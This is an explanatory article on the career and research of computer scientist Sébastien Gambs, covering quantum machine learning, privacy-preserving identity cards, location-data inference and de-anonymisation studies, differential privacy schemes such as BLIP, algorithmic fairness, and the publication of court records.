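# Sébastien Gambs: career and research from Université de Montréal to a Canada Research Chair at UQAM

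## Training in Montréal and research on quantum learning, 2000 to 2008

Sébastien Gambs is a computer scientist at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). He works on privacy, above all the privacy of location data, and on the fairness and transparency of machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples. His early research at the Université de Montréal was mostly about other things: teaching software and quantum information. In the biography he wrote for UQAM he lists these degrees and posts:

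- 2000: BSc (Honours) in computer science, Teesside University, United Kingdom.
- 2003: MSc in computer science, Université de Montréal.
- 2008: PhD in computer science, Université de Montréal.
- Between the PhD and September 2009: postdoctoral researcher at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory of the French national research centre in Toulouse.
- September 2009 to December 2015: joint research chair in Security of Information Systems, Université de Rennes 1 and Inria, the French computer science institute.
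- June 2014: *habilitation à diriger des recherches* (HDR), the French qualification, taken after a doctorate, for supervising doctoral research.
- January 2016: member of the computer science department at UQAM.
- December 2017: Canada Research Chair (Tier 2) in Privacy-preserving and Ethical Analysis of Big Data. A Tier 2 chair is a federally funded post for emerging researchers, who hold it for five years and can renew it once.

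Gambs divides his privacy research into "attack" and "defense", by analogy with computer security. On the attack side, he studies what an outsider can work out from the data that services such as phone navigation collect. An inference attack uses data that people have disclosed to deduce personal facts that they have not. For instance, the place where a phone usually stays overnight is probably its owner's home. On the defense side, he designs privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit what others learn about a person or give that person control over the data.

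Differential privacy, one of the subjects on his list, is a mathematical guarantee for the defence. It caps the influence of any one person's data on a published result. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so the output reveals very little about whether the input included a given person's data. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72, so the protection is weaker.

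### QUANTI and the master's thesis

Gambs did his master's degree in two laboratories at once. His thesis director, Esma Aïmeur, belonged to HÉRON, a laboratory for intelligent tutoring systems. His co-director, Gilles Brassard, belonged to the laboratory for theoretical and quantum computing. Brassard and Charles Bennett had published a protocol for distributing secret keys by quantum means in 1984. Alain Tapp, who later co-authored work with Gambs, sat on the thesis jury.

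The two laboratories had a joint project, QUANTI, to build a tutoring system for quantum computing that would adapt its teaching to each student. Such a system needs a curriculum (a structured store of the subject matter) and a student model (an estimate of what the student already knows). Gambs (2003) worked on both in *Développement d’un curriculum et d’un modèle de l’apprenant orientés vers un domaine multidisciplinaire*. The curriculum was awkward to develop because quantum computing draws on computer science, mathematics, physics and chemistry, and its few experts live far apart and do not always use terms in the same way.

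The tool he describes therefore separates defining terms from connecting them. Experts first fill a dictionary in which each definition is labelled with a discipline, so that "entropy" can have different meanings for physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. They then link the entries into a network using relations such as prerequisite, example, analogy and "false friend". The experts work remotely on a shared server, and a simple protocol settles their disagreements. If two experts from different disciplines disagree about a term that clearly belongs to one of those disciplines, the system keeps the specialist's definition. If the term belongs to both disciplines, or if the experts share a discipline, it keeps both definitions.

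An expert who has to draw such a network from memory may want guidance about the order in which to enter the links. Aïmeur and Brassard invented an algorithm for this, HAKE (Hybrid Algorithm for Knowledge Elicitation), and Gambs evaluated it. His example was a food chain with grass at the root. In a depth-first procedure, the expert names one animal that eats grass, such as the mouse, then what eats the mouse, and so on, and may have forgotten the other grass-eaters by the time they return to the root. In a breadth-first procedure, the expert names all the grass-eaters, then everything that eats any of them, and continues level by level, which in a deep network means jumping between distant topics. With HAKE, the expert first lists all the grass-eaters, then completes the mouse's whole branch before moving to the next grass-eater, the grasshopper.

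In autumn 2002, 45 volunteers tried all three algorithms. They entered the food chain freely from a printed sheet, then again guided by each algorithm, and finally entered a network of pizza ingredients freely without a sheet. To compare a volunteer's own order with an algorithm's, Gambs counted the fewest swaps of two links needed to turn one order into the other.

| Measure (averages, except the votes) | Depth-first | Breadth-first | HAKE |
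|---|---|---|---|
| Time to enter the food chain | 7 min 17 s | 5 min 30 s | 5 min 10 s |
| Exchanges from volunteers' own order, food chain | 7.56 | 6.07 | 5.91 |
| Exchanges from volunteers' own order, pizza | 6.15 | 4.89 | 4.52 |
| Valid links missed | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Votes for "most natural" | 7 | 24 | 13 |

Depth-first did worst throughout. The outcome between HAKE and breadth-first is much less clear, and Gambs called it mixed. HAKE did better on the objective measures, but every volunteer used it last, after entering the same network three times, and that practice alone could explain the better time and fewer omissions. This objection doesn't apply to the first comparison of orders, because the volunteers had entered the food chain freely before they met any algorithm, but there HAKE led breadth-first by only 0.16 of an exchange. Gambs designed a second experiment to address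 these faults, with 142 volunteers, a random order of algorithms, larger networks that nobody saw on paper, and new measures of distance.

The other half of the thesis deals with students who are new to the system. Gambs used CLARISSE, a machine-learning algorithm that sorts cases into groups and produces rules describing them, to find natural categories among students who had answered an online questionnaire. A decision tree then places each new student in a category, and the system starts with a student model for that category. Scores in categories 3 to 7 overlapped, so a student's total mark alone would not have distinguished them. A 2002 paper on CLARISSE is the earliest entry in the CSAuthors publication list *Sébastien Gambs*.

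### Learning from quantum states

In the thesis Gambs also remarked that one could ask whether any branch of classical computing would benefit from quantum computing, and he used artificial intelligence as his example. He pursued this idea in his doctorate. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Sébastien Gambs* gives the dissertation's title as *Quantum Learning* (2008) and lists Brassard and Aïmeur as advisors. In his UQAM biography, Gambs names only Brassard as supervisor, but the publication record is consistent with the listing of both, since Aïmeur co-wrote the main papers on quantum learning from those years.

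Machine learning ordinarily starts from classical observations of classical objects, such as a table of measurements, perhaps with a label for each row. In 2006, Aïmeur, Brassard and Gambs asked what happens if the training examples are quantum states. In *Machine Learning in a Quantum World*, a talk on this joint work, Gambs (2006) imagined a space probe returning with samples of an unknown quantum phenomenon, which raises the question of what anyone could learn from them.

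Quantum data are difficult to learn from. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, and describing a state of d qubits takes 2^d numbers. Yet no measurement extracts more than d classical bits from the state, measuring generally disturbs it, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Each additional copy of a quantum example is therefore useful because it allows another measurement, whereas a second copy of a classical example adds no information.

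Aïmeur, Brassard and Gambs made this precise by defining "learning classes". Each class specifies whether the goal of the learning is classical or quantum, along with the form of the data or the learner's equipment. Ordinary machine learning is one class, and classical learning with the help of a quantum computer is another. For quantum goals, one class covers learners who have a full classical description of every training state, and a series of classes covers learners who have one copy of each state, two copies, and so on.

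These last classes form a hierarchy, since an extra copy never makes learning harder. In the limit of infinitely many copies, the learner can reconstruct the full description by repeated measurement, a procedure known as tomography. Measuring several copies jointly sometimes yields more information than measuring them separately. In 2008, Gambs still listed as an open question whether each class allows strictly more learning than the one below it.

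To group similar states, a learner needs a measure of similarity. The three used state fidelity, F = |⟨φ|ψ⟩|², which runs from 0 for perfectly distinguishable states to 1 for identical ones. Other researchers had already devised a circuit that estimates it, the control-swap test. A helper qubit starts in state 0, and a gate puts it into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The circuit then exchanges the states |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩ if the helper is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. After a second gate of the first kind, the whole system is in the state

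½|0⟩(|ψ⟩|φ⟩ + |φ⟩|ψ⟩) + ½|1⟩(|ψ⟩|φ⟩ − |φ⟩|ψ⟩).

If the two states are identical, the second bracket vanishes and measuring the helper always gives 0. Otherwise, the measurement gives 1 with probability ½ − ½F, so at a fidelity of 0.5 it gives 1 a quarter of the time. The same formula can be used to estimate the fidelity from repeated runs. If 25 of 100 runs give 1, the estimate is 1 − 2 × 25/100 = 0.5. Each run irreversibly disturbs the copies it uses, so 100 runs use up 100 copies of each state, and the estimate still has a sampling uncertainty of about ±0.09.

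That is a large number of copies, but tomography needs more. Gambs gives the fidelity of the best reconstruction from k copies of a state in a space of dimension D as (k + 1)/(k + D). For 13 qubits, D is 8,192, so even a fidelity of one half takes 8,190 copies.

Gambs tested the less demanding method in a simulation, using five clusters of 20 states, each with 13 qubits. Each cluster consisted of random perturbations of a random central state, and their fidelity with that state never fell below a set threshold. The program estimated the fidelity of every pair of states with the control-swap test and passed the estimates to a variant of k-medians, a standard clustering method. Gambs lowered the threshold from 1 towards 0.1 and averaged the quality of the clustering over five trials. His graph plots quality on a scale from 0.6 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The random baseline is about 0.37.

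This works as a proof of concept, but the test was easy. Two random 13-qubit states have an average fidelity of about 1/8,192, so the five centres were almost perfectly distinguishable from the start. Real laboratory data may be harder to separate.

### Faster clustering on a quantum computer

The next papers returned to classical data and used a quantum computer to save time. In *Quantum Clustering Algorithms* (2007), Aïmeur, Brassard and Gambs replaced the slowest steps of three standard clustering methods with variants of Grover's algorithm, which finds one marked item among n with about √n queries, where a classical search needs n/2 on average. Their longer journal version, *Quantum speed-up for unsupervised learning* (2012), appeared in the 2013 volume of *Machine Learning* and added further tasks.

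In divisive clustering and k-medians, for example, the savings come from a faster search. Divisive clustering splits a data set around the two points that lie farthest apart. Finding them means searching about n² pairs, which Grover's method can do in about n queries, the square root of that number. In k-medians, the slow step is finding a cluster's median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Adding up the distances for one candidate takes n queries, whether the algorithm is classical or quantum, but the quantum search needs only about √n of these sums instead of n, for a total of about n^(3/2) queries.

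| Task | Classical queries | Quantum queries |
|---|---|---|
| Divisive clustering, balanced clusters | n² | n log n |
| k-medians, one iteration, k equal clusters | n²/k | n^(3/2)/√k |
| Graph linking each point to its k nearest neighbours | n² | √k · n^(3/2) |
| Outlier detection from that graph | n² | √k · n^(3/2) |
| Choice of k well-spread starting centres | k²n | k²√n |

The entries are orders of growth and leave out constant factors. With a million points, n² is a trillion and n^(3/2) is a billion. The journal version also includes a method for two parties who each hold half the data to run k-medians by exchanging qubits. For large data sets, this takes less communication than sending all the data to one place, if k and the number of iterations stay small.

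These results depend on an oracle, a black box that returns the distance between any two points and can be queried in superposition. The table counts only queries to the oracle. Aïmeur and colleagues say this assumption is unrealistic in practice, though they point to designs for quantum memory that could serve as the oracle. They also warn against the obvious way to build one, writing all n² distances into memory, because that takes n² steps and would cancel the speedup.

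Their comparison is also limited because it includes only classical methods that use nothing but the distances between points. If the points have few coordinates and the program can read them, a classical tree structure finds nearest neighbours so quickly that the quantum version has no significant advantage. The quantum algorithms also reach the same kind of answer sooner without improving the clusters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) still built on the approach in *Quantum k-medoids algorithm using parallel amplitude estimation*, taking up the k-medians algorithm (also called k-medoids), which updates the centres with a quantum method but assigns points to them classically.

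### Quantum classification

Gambs returned to quantum data in *Quantum classification* (2008), which he wrote alone. The learner has a training set of labelled quantum states and must identify the class of an unknown state from a single copy. Quantum mechanics limits how low the error can be. For two classes, a result Carl Helstrom published in 1976 gives the minimum error as ½ − ½D, where D measures how far apart the classes are once each is weighted by its probability. If each class is a single state, the two are equally likely and their fidelity is 0.5, the best measurement still errs about 15 per cent of the time. A classical program can always classify its training examples correctly by memorising them, but a quantum classifier with one copy cannot guarantee this unless the classes are perfectly distinguishable.

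Gambs assumes a "Helstrom oracle", which uses up some number t of copies of each training state and returns the best two-class measurement. The paper does not construct a learning algorithm that achieves the minimum error. To use the oracle for other tasks, he borrows reductions from classical machine learning, which are methods for solving one task with a solver for another.

For a problem with k classes, he gives several methods. "One against all" trains a separate classifier to tell each class from the rest. It takes on the order of kt copies of each training state, and k copies of the unknown state to classify it. A binary tree, which halves the set of candidate classes at each step, reduces these to t log k and log k. With eight classes, the first method needs eight copies of the unknown state and the tree needs three. The tree also has a better error guarantee. If each two-class measurement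 errs 2 per cent of the time and all eight classes are equally likely, the error is at most 14 per cent for one against all and 6 per cent for the tree.

When the learner has full classical descriptions of the states, a known technique, the Pretty Good Measurement, needs only a single copy, and its error is at most the square root of the best possible error. If the best possible error is 1 per cent, for example, the technique's error is at most 10 per cent. Examples can also carry weights, so that some mistakes count more than others. Gambs handles weighted examples by training a small fixed number of classifiers on random selections that favour the heavier ones, then combining the classifiers' votes.

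These results are conditional, as Gambs acknowledges. He left open whether any learning algorithm can replace the oracle, how many copies it would need, and for which sets of states a circuit of reasonable size could carry out the measurement. He considered only errors on the training states and left for later work how well such a classifier would perform on new states, which he called the essence of machine learning.

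### A first step towards privacy

Two titles from 2007 in the CSAuthors list *Sébastien Gambs*, "Anonymous Quantum Communication" and "Privacy-preserving boosting", point to his later field. The second is not on a quantum topic and appeared in the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*.

Boosting combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, into one accurate classifier. After each round, it gives more weight to the examples that the latest weak classifier got wrong, so that the next one concentrates on them. At the end, the weak classifiers vote. Gambs worked on a quantum analogue of boosting in 2006. In the 2007 paper, several parties each hold a data set and would all benefit from a classifier trained on the combined data. They compute that classifier jointly, round by round, without sharing their data sets with one another.

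## Identity and location privacy in Toulouse and Rennes, 2008 to 2015

Gambs made privacy his main subject after his doctorate. As a CNRS postdoctoral researcher at LAAS in Toulouse, he worked with Yves Deswarte on the "privacy-preserving identity card", as he calls it in his UQAM biography.

### An identity card that answers yes or no

A shop assistant who checks an ordinary identity card to see whether a customer is 18 also learns the customer's name and exact date of birth. Deswarte and Gambs raised this objection in their 2009 slides, *Towards a Privacy-Preserving National Identity Card*, and added that a lookalike can use such a card and a forger can copy it. Electronic cards are harder to forge, but other people can read their data and match it with other records, which makes the holder easier to trace.

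Their card would give only yes-or-no answers. To issue one, a town hall checks the holder's identity, scans a biometric feature such as a fingerprint, and sends everything securely to the government office that makes the card. The office stores the data in a tamper-proof chip and prints nothing personal on the plastic. Suppose the holder, Alice, wants to prove that she is an adult:

1. Alice inserts the card into a reader. The card works only by contact, so nobody can read it by radio while it is in her pocket.
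2. The reader presents a certificate signed by an official authority. The certificate contains the reader's public encryption key and lists the questions that this reader may put to a card.
3. The reader sends a random number, and the card signs it with a group signature. Each card has its own secret signing key, but a single public key verifies the signatures of all cards. The reader can therefore tell that the card is genuine, but not which card it is.
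4. Alice scans her fingerprint, and the chip compares the scan with the stored one. Two scans of the same finger never match exactly, so the chip first applies an error-correcting code, which removes small differences.
5. The reader sends the date and the question whether the holder is at least 18.
6. The chip returns yes or no, encrypted so that only this reader can decrypt it.

The shop learns one bit of information. The card has no number, so the shop cannot use it to link Alice's visits. Much of the protection depends on the list of permitted questions in step 2. A reader that could choose any age threshold could halve the range of possible ages with each question and find the age of anyone under 128 in seven questions.

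The chip has to keep the data secret, check the fingerprint properly, refuse questions not on the list and give true answers. In the simplest version, the shop has no other evidence that an answer is true. A thief who extracted one chip's signing key could build a card that answers yes to everything, and the group signature would hide which card the key came from. Deswarte and Gambs proposed two ways to rely less on the chip. One is to encrypt the stored data with a key derived from the holder's fingerprint. The other is to replace the bare "yes" with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves to the card reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

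*The Challenges Raised by the Privacy-Preserving Identity Card* (Deswarte and Gambs, 2012) classified the threats against the card and set out research problems for cryptographers. An earlier abstract, *Extensions to the Privacy-preserving Identity Card*, described several difficulties with possible new uses, including using the card online. A criminal could set up a fake shop and relay messages between a victim's card and a real shop, so that the victim pays for music the criminal buys. A phone containing the card could not decrypt the card's answers, but it could record the questions, which alone reveal habits such as regular trips to the swimming pool. In an online election, the card could prove that someone is entitled to vote, but it could not prevent another person from threatening the voter with a gun.

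They also considered letting the authorities lift a holder's anonymity in extreme cases, such as a murder in a room that only one cardholder had entered. This would help an investigation, but they acknowledged it could also reduce people's confidence in the card. They also doubted whether one card should have so many functions, because a single successful attack would expose all of them. They thought the technology already existed in 2009 but left open whether any state would adopt it.

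### The chair in Rennes and the GEPETO toolkit

The journal version, *A Proposal for a Privacy-preserving National Identity Card* (Deswarte and Gambs, 2010), appeared after Gambs had left Toulouse. In Rennes, he held the joint chair in Security of Information Systems and belonged to CIDre, a computer security research group. He continued to work with LAAS, where his main collaborators on location privacy were Marc-Olivier Killijian and Miguel Núñez del Prado Cortez.

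The three studied what someone can learn from a "mobility trace", which consists of an identifier, a position and a time. One simple rule takes the last stop before midnight as the home, and another takes the most stable location during the day as the workplace. Online tools turn the coordinates into an address, and a telephone directory gives the names of people who live there. In his lecture slides *Privacy in scientific data*, Gambs (2014) used the example of a taxi driver's house. He also pointed out that such attacks are difficult to evaluate because researchers often do not know where the people in a data set really live.

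Data owners can make these attacks harder by "sanitising" the data. They can add random noise to each position, keep fewer readings, or replace exact positions with an area that at least k people share. Each method makes the data less useful. Gambs, Killijian and Núñez del Prado Cortez (2011), in *Show Me How You Move*, described GEPETO (GEoPrivacy Enhancing TOolkit), an open-source toolkit for studying this trade-off. A researcher can use it to load a data set, sanitise it, attack the result, display it on a map and measure how useful the data still is.

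GEPETO's attacks include three algorithms that find the places where a person spends time. The first discards all location readings taken in motion and looks for dense groups among the rest. The second groups consecutive readings that are close together and keeps the group if the person stayed long enough. Gambs and colleagues designed the third, TD Cluster, to handle noise better. It divides the readings into time windows and accepts a window as a place even if a small share of its readings fall outside the expected radius.

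### Mobility Markov chains

In the same 2011 paper, Gambs and colleagues introduced the mobility Markov chain, which summarises the places a person visits and how they move between them. Its states are the places the person visits often, plus one state for all the infrequent ones. The probability of each transition is the share of departures from one place that lead to another. To learn the chain, a program finds the places, labels each stationary reading with the nearest one, merges successive readings with the same label and counts the moves.

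Take an invented person with three places and 42 recorded moves:

| From | To home | To work | To gym | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Work | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| Gym | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The 0.10 from home to home stands for trips to somewhere unlisted, such as a car wash, followed by a return. To predict the next place, the program picks the largest probability in the row, so it predicts that someone at work will go home. This rule is right for 16 + 12 + 6 = 34 of these 42 moves, or 81 per cent. The table can also be used to predict more than one move ahead. For example, the chance that someone now at home will be at home again after two moves is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.71.

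The structure of a chain can also suggest what the places are. One real person in the paper had four frequent places. Every other state in the chain led to one of them, usually with high probability, so Gambs and colleagues took it to be the home. From there, the person went 47 per cent of the time to a second busy place, which was probably work. A third place came after home or work and usually led back home, which fits a sports club. The person went to the last place only from home and always returned home afterwards, so they labelled it leisure, perhaps weekend shopping.

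In *Next place prediction using mobility Markov chains* (2012), Gambs, Killijian and Núñez del Prado Cortez tested how well such chains predict movements. They learned each person's chain from half of the record and used it to predict the other half. They used three data sets: a synthetic one, Phonetic, and Geolife, which contains GPS traces gathered by Microsoft researchers. They also compared chains based on the last one, two or three places. A chain based on one place gives the same prediction for someone at the supermarket whether they came from work or from home. Chains based on two places can distinguish these cases, and they gave the best results. According to Gambs, the success rate was between 70 and 95 per cent.

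These rates are high partly because daily life is repetitive. In the invented example, a rule that uses only the person's current place reaches 81 per cent on the data used to build it. The method predicts where someone will go next but not when, and it cannot predict a visit to a place the person has never been. The three researchers had proposed a variant in 2011 that divides time into slices, so that, for example, home in the morning and home in the evening are separate states.

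### Finding a person in an anonymous data set

A chain that describes someone's habits well enough can identify them. Gambs, Killijian and Núñez del Prado Cortez presented a de-anonymisation attack based on this at a conference in 2013. The attacker knows some people's names and has observed their past movements. Later, the attacker obtains a new data set without names, builds a chain for each person in it, and looks for the closest match to each known chain. The conference paper gives two ways of measuring the distance between chains, and their extended journal version, *De-anonymization attack on geolocated data* (2014), gives four.

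The "stationary" distance uses the share of visits that each place receives in the long run, which in the example above is 20/42, 16/42 and 6/42, or about 0.48, 0.38 and 0.14. The program finds the nearest place in the other chain to each place in the first, then adds up the distances, weighted by these shares. If an anonymous chain's nearest places are 100 metres from the known home and workplace and one kilometre from the gym, the weighted sum is 0.48 × 0.1 + 0.38 × 0.1 + 0.14 × 1 ≈ 0.23 km. For a stranger whose nearest places are all five kilometres away, it is 5 km. The program repeats the calculation starting from the other chain and averages the two results.

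The "proximity" distance compares places by rank. Two chains score ten points if their most visited places are close together, five if their next most visited places are, and so on. More points mean a smaller distance. The best attack, "stat-prox", used the stationary distance when it gave a close match and the proximity distance otherwise.

To test the attack, Gambs and colleagues split each person's record in chronological order, using the first half as what the attacker already knew and the second half as the anonymous data. Stat-prox identified 35 to 45 per cent of the people in Geolife, depending on the time between recorded positions. It also identified 42 per cent of 157 people in a Nokia data set from Lausanne, where a random guess would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Keeping only one reading every two minutes, instead of one every few seconds, did little to protect the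 people whom the attack could still model.

These percentages leave out many people. Geolife had 178 users, but at most 81 had a chain with more than one place in this experiment, and only 59 did at the lowest recording rate. Even if the attack identified 45 per cent of the 81, that would be about 36 people, a fifth of the data set. The attacker also needs a long record of the target's past movements. Gambs and colleagues estimated that a representative chain takes at least 30 per cent of a person's readings. They also assumed that the attacker had already observed everyone in the anonymous data. In practice, the data might include many strangers, and some could be closer matches than the right person.

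Earlier studies had reported higher success rates, sometimes 90 per cent, but several had drawn the attacker's knowledge and the anonymous data from the same records. When Gambs and colleagues did this too, their rate rose to nearly 100 per cent on all five data sets they tried, which also included San Francisco taxis and vehicles in Borlänge, Sweden. This is good evidence that the method of testing can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. To find someone in next year's data, an attacker has to recognise habits that persist, and the lower figures measure how well the attack does this.

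### BLIP: hiding items in a profile

Gambs also worked on defences. A recommendation service, for example, has to compare its users' tastes. Differential privacy can protect each comparison, but the privacy losses add up, so a hundred comparisons with ε = 0.1 can have a combined ε of 10. In *BLIP* (short for "BLoom-and-flIP"), published in 2012, Mohammad Alaggan, Gambs and Anne-Marie Kermarrec proposed avoiding this by having each user publish a single randomised summary of their profile. Anyone can compare it with other summaries any number of times without further loss of privacy. The guarantee applies to one item in a profile, such as a film, not to one person in a database. Alaggan had already worked on privacy between users' machines in a 2010 master's thesis at Inria, *Privacy preservation in peer-to-peer gossiping networks in presence of a passive adversary*, supervised by Kermarrec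 and Gambs.

The summary is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For each item in the profile, K hash functions pick K positions, and the program sets those bits to 1. People with many items in common therefore have many 1s in the same positions. BLIP then flips every bit independently with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(ε/K)).

The formula follows from the definition of differential privacy. Adding or removing one item changes at most K bits of the original filter. For each of these bits, the published value is at most (1 − p)/p = e^(ε/K) times as likely with the item as without it. Over K bits, the ratio is at most e^ε.

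In *Challenging differential privacy* (2014), Balu, Furon and Gambs used 5,000-bit filters with K = 20. For ε = 8, BLIP flips each bit with probability 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 0.40, so it flips about 2,000 bits per filter.

This makes comparisons much less accurate. If two users' filters differ in 10 per cent of positions before flipping, they will differ in about 48.4 per cent afterwards, on average; if they differ in 20 per cent before, the average afterwards is 48.8 per cent. Chance typically moves these figures by about 0.7 of a percentage point, so one comparison is not enough to distinguish the two cases reliably. A larger ε reduces the error but weakens privacy.

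Raghavendran Balu, Teddy Furon and Gambs wanted to know how much protection a given ε provides in practice, so they tried to reconstruct profiles from the published summaries. The original BLIP paper included an attack that tests one item at a time, whereas the new attack searches for a whole set of items that would explain the noisy filter. There are too many possible sets to check them all, so the program starts with a random profile and repeatedly changes one entry at random, favouring changes that fit the filter better. After 1,000 steps to reduce the influence of the starting profile, it records 19,000 profiles and counts how often each item appears in them.

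They tested both attacks on two data sets of real profiles: films people liked on MovieLens and news stories people read on Digg. At ε = 8, the new attack recovered almost half of a profile, while the item-by-item attack did no better than guessing the most popular items. A designer could have concluded from the item-by-item attack alone that this setting was safe. They obtained very similar results against JLT, a scheme by other researchers that adds noise to a list of real numbers instead of flipping bits.

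Popularity explains part of this success, since the best reconstruction on MovieLens still scored 0.23 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 at ε = 0, where the published bits are pure noise. The attack also does not break the mathematical guarantee, which is very weak at ε = 8 because it allows an output to be almost 3,000 times as likely with an item as without it. The flip probability of 40 per cent makes this setting look much safer than it is, because each item leaves traces in up to 20 bits and an attacker can combine them. Balu and colleagues recommended using attacks like theirs to choose ε. Alaggan, Cunche and Gambs later adapted BLIP to count people from their devices' radio signals in *Privacy-preserving Wi-Fi Analytics* (2018).

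### The habilitation

In June 2014, Gambs defended his habilitation, "Protection of Privacy in the Information Society". In his lecture that November, he named data minimisation and data sovereignty as the two principles behind privacy-enhancing technologies. He and Deswarte had based their identity card on both.

He also discussed what the law should count as anonymous. The European data protection directive of 1995 did not apply to data from which nobody could reasonably identify a person. Under the draft regulation meant to replace it, this judgement should also take account of cost, time and available technology. Gambs concluded that data owners should regularly assess the risk of re-identification, because data that are private today may stop being private when someone publishes another data set.

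## The UQAM professorship, the Canada Research Chair and public roles, 2016 to 2026

In January 2016, Gambs joined UQAM's computer science department, the university's LATECE research laboratory and the cybersecurity network SERENE-RISC. He continued to work on anonymisation and organised an international meeting on the subject in Shonan, Japan, with Hiroaki Kikuchi and Josep Domingo-Ferrer. His interests were also widening, and the events he announced in *News* in July 2017 included a session on the transparency and responsibility of algorithms.

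Five months later he took up the Canada Research Chair. In his UQAM biography he names two long-term issues that match the chair's title. One is the tension between protecting privacy and analysing very large data sets ("Big Data"). The other is whether systems that make personalised decisions are fair, transparent and accountable. In 2022 and 2023 he held visiting posts at the University of British Columbia and at IRISA, a computer science laboratory in Rennes.

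### The rules and status of the chair

Only a university can nominate a researcher for a Canada Research Chair, and at least three experts review each nomination. Under the rules in the program's *Nominate a Chair*, a Tier 2 candidate should normally have held a first independent research post for less than ten years. Gambs had started his chair in Rennes eight years earlier.

At current rates, the university receives $100,000 a year for a Tier 2 chair over a five-year term, plus a research stipend of $20,000 a year in the first term, or $600,000 in total. A second term brings another $500,000. A researcher can hold Tier 2 chairs for no more than two terms, even at different universities.

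A five-year term that began in December 2017 would have ended in late 2022. The Canada Research Chairs Program requires a renewed chair to start the day after the first term ends. The Québec news site Pieuvre described Gambs as the chairholder in spring 2024, and a copy of LATECE's profile of him from May 2026 still did so. Both descriptions fit a second term, which would run until late 2027, but neither page mentions a renewal or an end date. The LATECE profile is also undated, and its publication list stops in 2024.

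### Why transparency does not remove bias

In 2018 Gambs set out his view of the field in a position paper, *Privacy and Ethical Challenges in Big Data*. He argued that when people cannot see how a personalised system works, they lose control over what it collects about them and cannot challenge its decisions. Yet he called transparency "only a prerequisite" for finding out whether an algorithm discriminates against a group; correcting the bias is a further step.

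Suppose a bank's program approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one group and 40 of every 100 from another. If the bank keeps its decisions secret, a rejected applicant knows only about her own refusal, which looks the same whether or not the program is fair. If the bank opens its records, a researcher can find the 20-point gap and look for the cause, perhaps a rule that favours certain postcodes. But opening the records doesn't change the approval rates. Someone still has to decide whether the gap is unjustified, change the program and check the result, and the bank may not want to do any of this unless the law requires it or customers demand it.

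The bank could also mislead people by publishing an explanation that makes an unfair program look fair, a practice that Gambs and his co-authors soon named fairwashing. To measure the gap between groups, a researcher must know which group each applicant belongs to, and privacy law often protects that information.

Gambs led a project on conflicts between privacy and ethical aims, funded by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and described in its *Privacy and ethics* (2021). His team combined computer science, law and ethics. Its other members were Ulrich Aïvodji, Aude Marie Marcoux and Dominic Martin at UQAM, Céline Castets-Renard at the University of Ottawa and Ignacio Cofone at McGill University. The team asked whether pursuing privacy and ethical aims together is always a "positive sum game", in which progress on one never sets back the other.

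The project produced a final report, a workshop, and papers on removing bias from personal data, on fairwashing, and on using a model's explanations to copy it. In the last case, the project's aims conflict. Telling a rejected loan applicant that she would have been approved with an income $3,000 higher helps her, but an outsider who collects enough of these explanations can reconstruct the model.

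### Legalia and the publication of court records

Courts have a similar problem, because the public has a right to see their decisions, which are full of personal facts. Gambs leads Legalia, a multidisciplinary project on the responsible development of AI in law. The Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the province's research funding body, pays for it through its AUDACE programme. Louis Béziaud, whose doctorate on AI and law Gambs supervised with Tristan Allard of IRISA, did related work.

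In *Online publication of court records* (2020), Allard, Béziaud and Gambs proposed a way to publish rulings without exposing the people in them. Open rulings allow citizens to check that judges follow the law, and in common-law countries past rulings are part of the law. For a long time, anyone who wanted to read one had to visit the courthouse or find a printed volume, and few people did. This "practical obscurity" protected litigants fairly well, but it disappears when a site such as CanLII puts 2.5 million Canadian decisions online. Companies also want to process rulings in bulk, for example to find similar cases or predict outcomes.

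The usual safeguard is redaction. Clerks replace names with initials or random letters, and towns with larger regions. They have to do much of this by hand because software makes mistakes, so it is slow and expensive. French courts issue 3.9 million decisions a year, of which the public can read fewer than 15,000. Even careful redaction can fail, as Allard and colleagues showed with real rulings:

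- A French court shortened the surnames of several footballers to initials but left their first names, their nicknames and the name of their club, Real Madrid.
- Another French ruling calls a man "Abdel X". He was suing Coca-Cola for using his surname as the name of a drink, and the ruling prints the name of the drink.
- A Québec youth court followed the strictest local rules, with letters for names and only a year of birth for each child. The text still describes two children, their parents, an aunt, and three half-siblings from two earlier relationships. Someone could compare that family tree with the family links on a social network.

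The three believe better redaction rules would not solve this. Nobody can list every combination of details that might identify a person, and software cannot recognise every way of phrasing the listed details. An attacker needs only one gap that the court has missed. The examples are convincing, but they come from a handful of rulings, and the three did not measure how often such attacks would succeed across a whole database.

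Their solution is to stop serving readers and software companies in the same way.

| | Precise access | Massive access |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Citizens, journalists, lawyers | Developers of legal software |
| What they receive | The text of individual rulings, redacted as now | Data computed from many rulings, such as word frequencies |
| Protection | Login and a limit on the number of rulings read | Login, differential privacy and a cap on total ε |

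Precise access restores some of the old obscurity because users can easily read one ruling but can copy the whole collection only slowly. For massive access, the system adds random noise to the data before releasing them and keeps a log of what each user has received.

The log lets the system keep a running total of each user's ε. If the administrator caps the total at 1, a company that requests two tables from the same rulings, each with ε = 0.4, has used 0.8, so the system would refuse a third table with the same ε. If the two tables came from separate sets of rulings with no people in common, the total would be 0.4, because each person's data would affect only one table.

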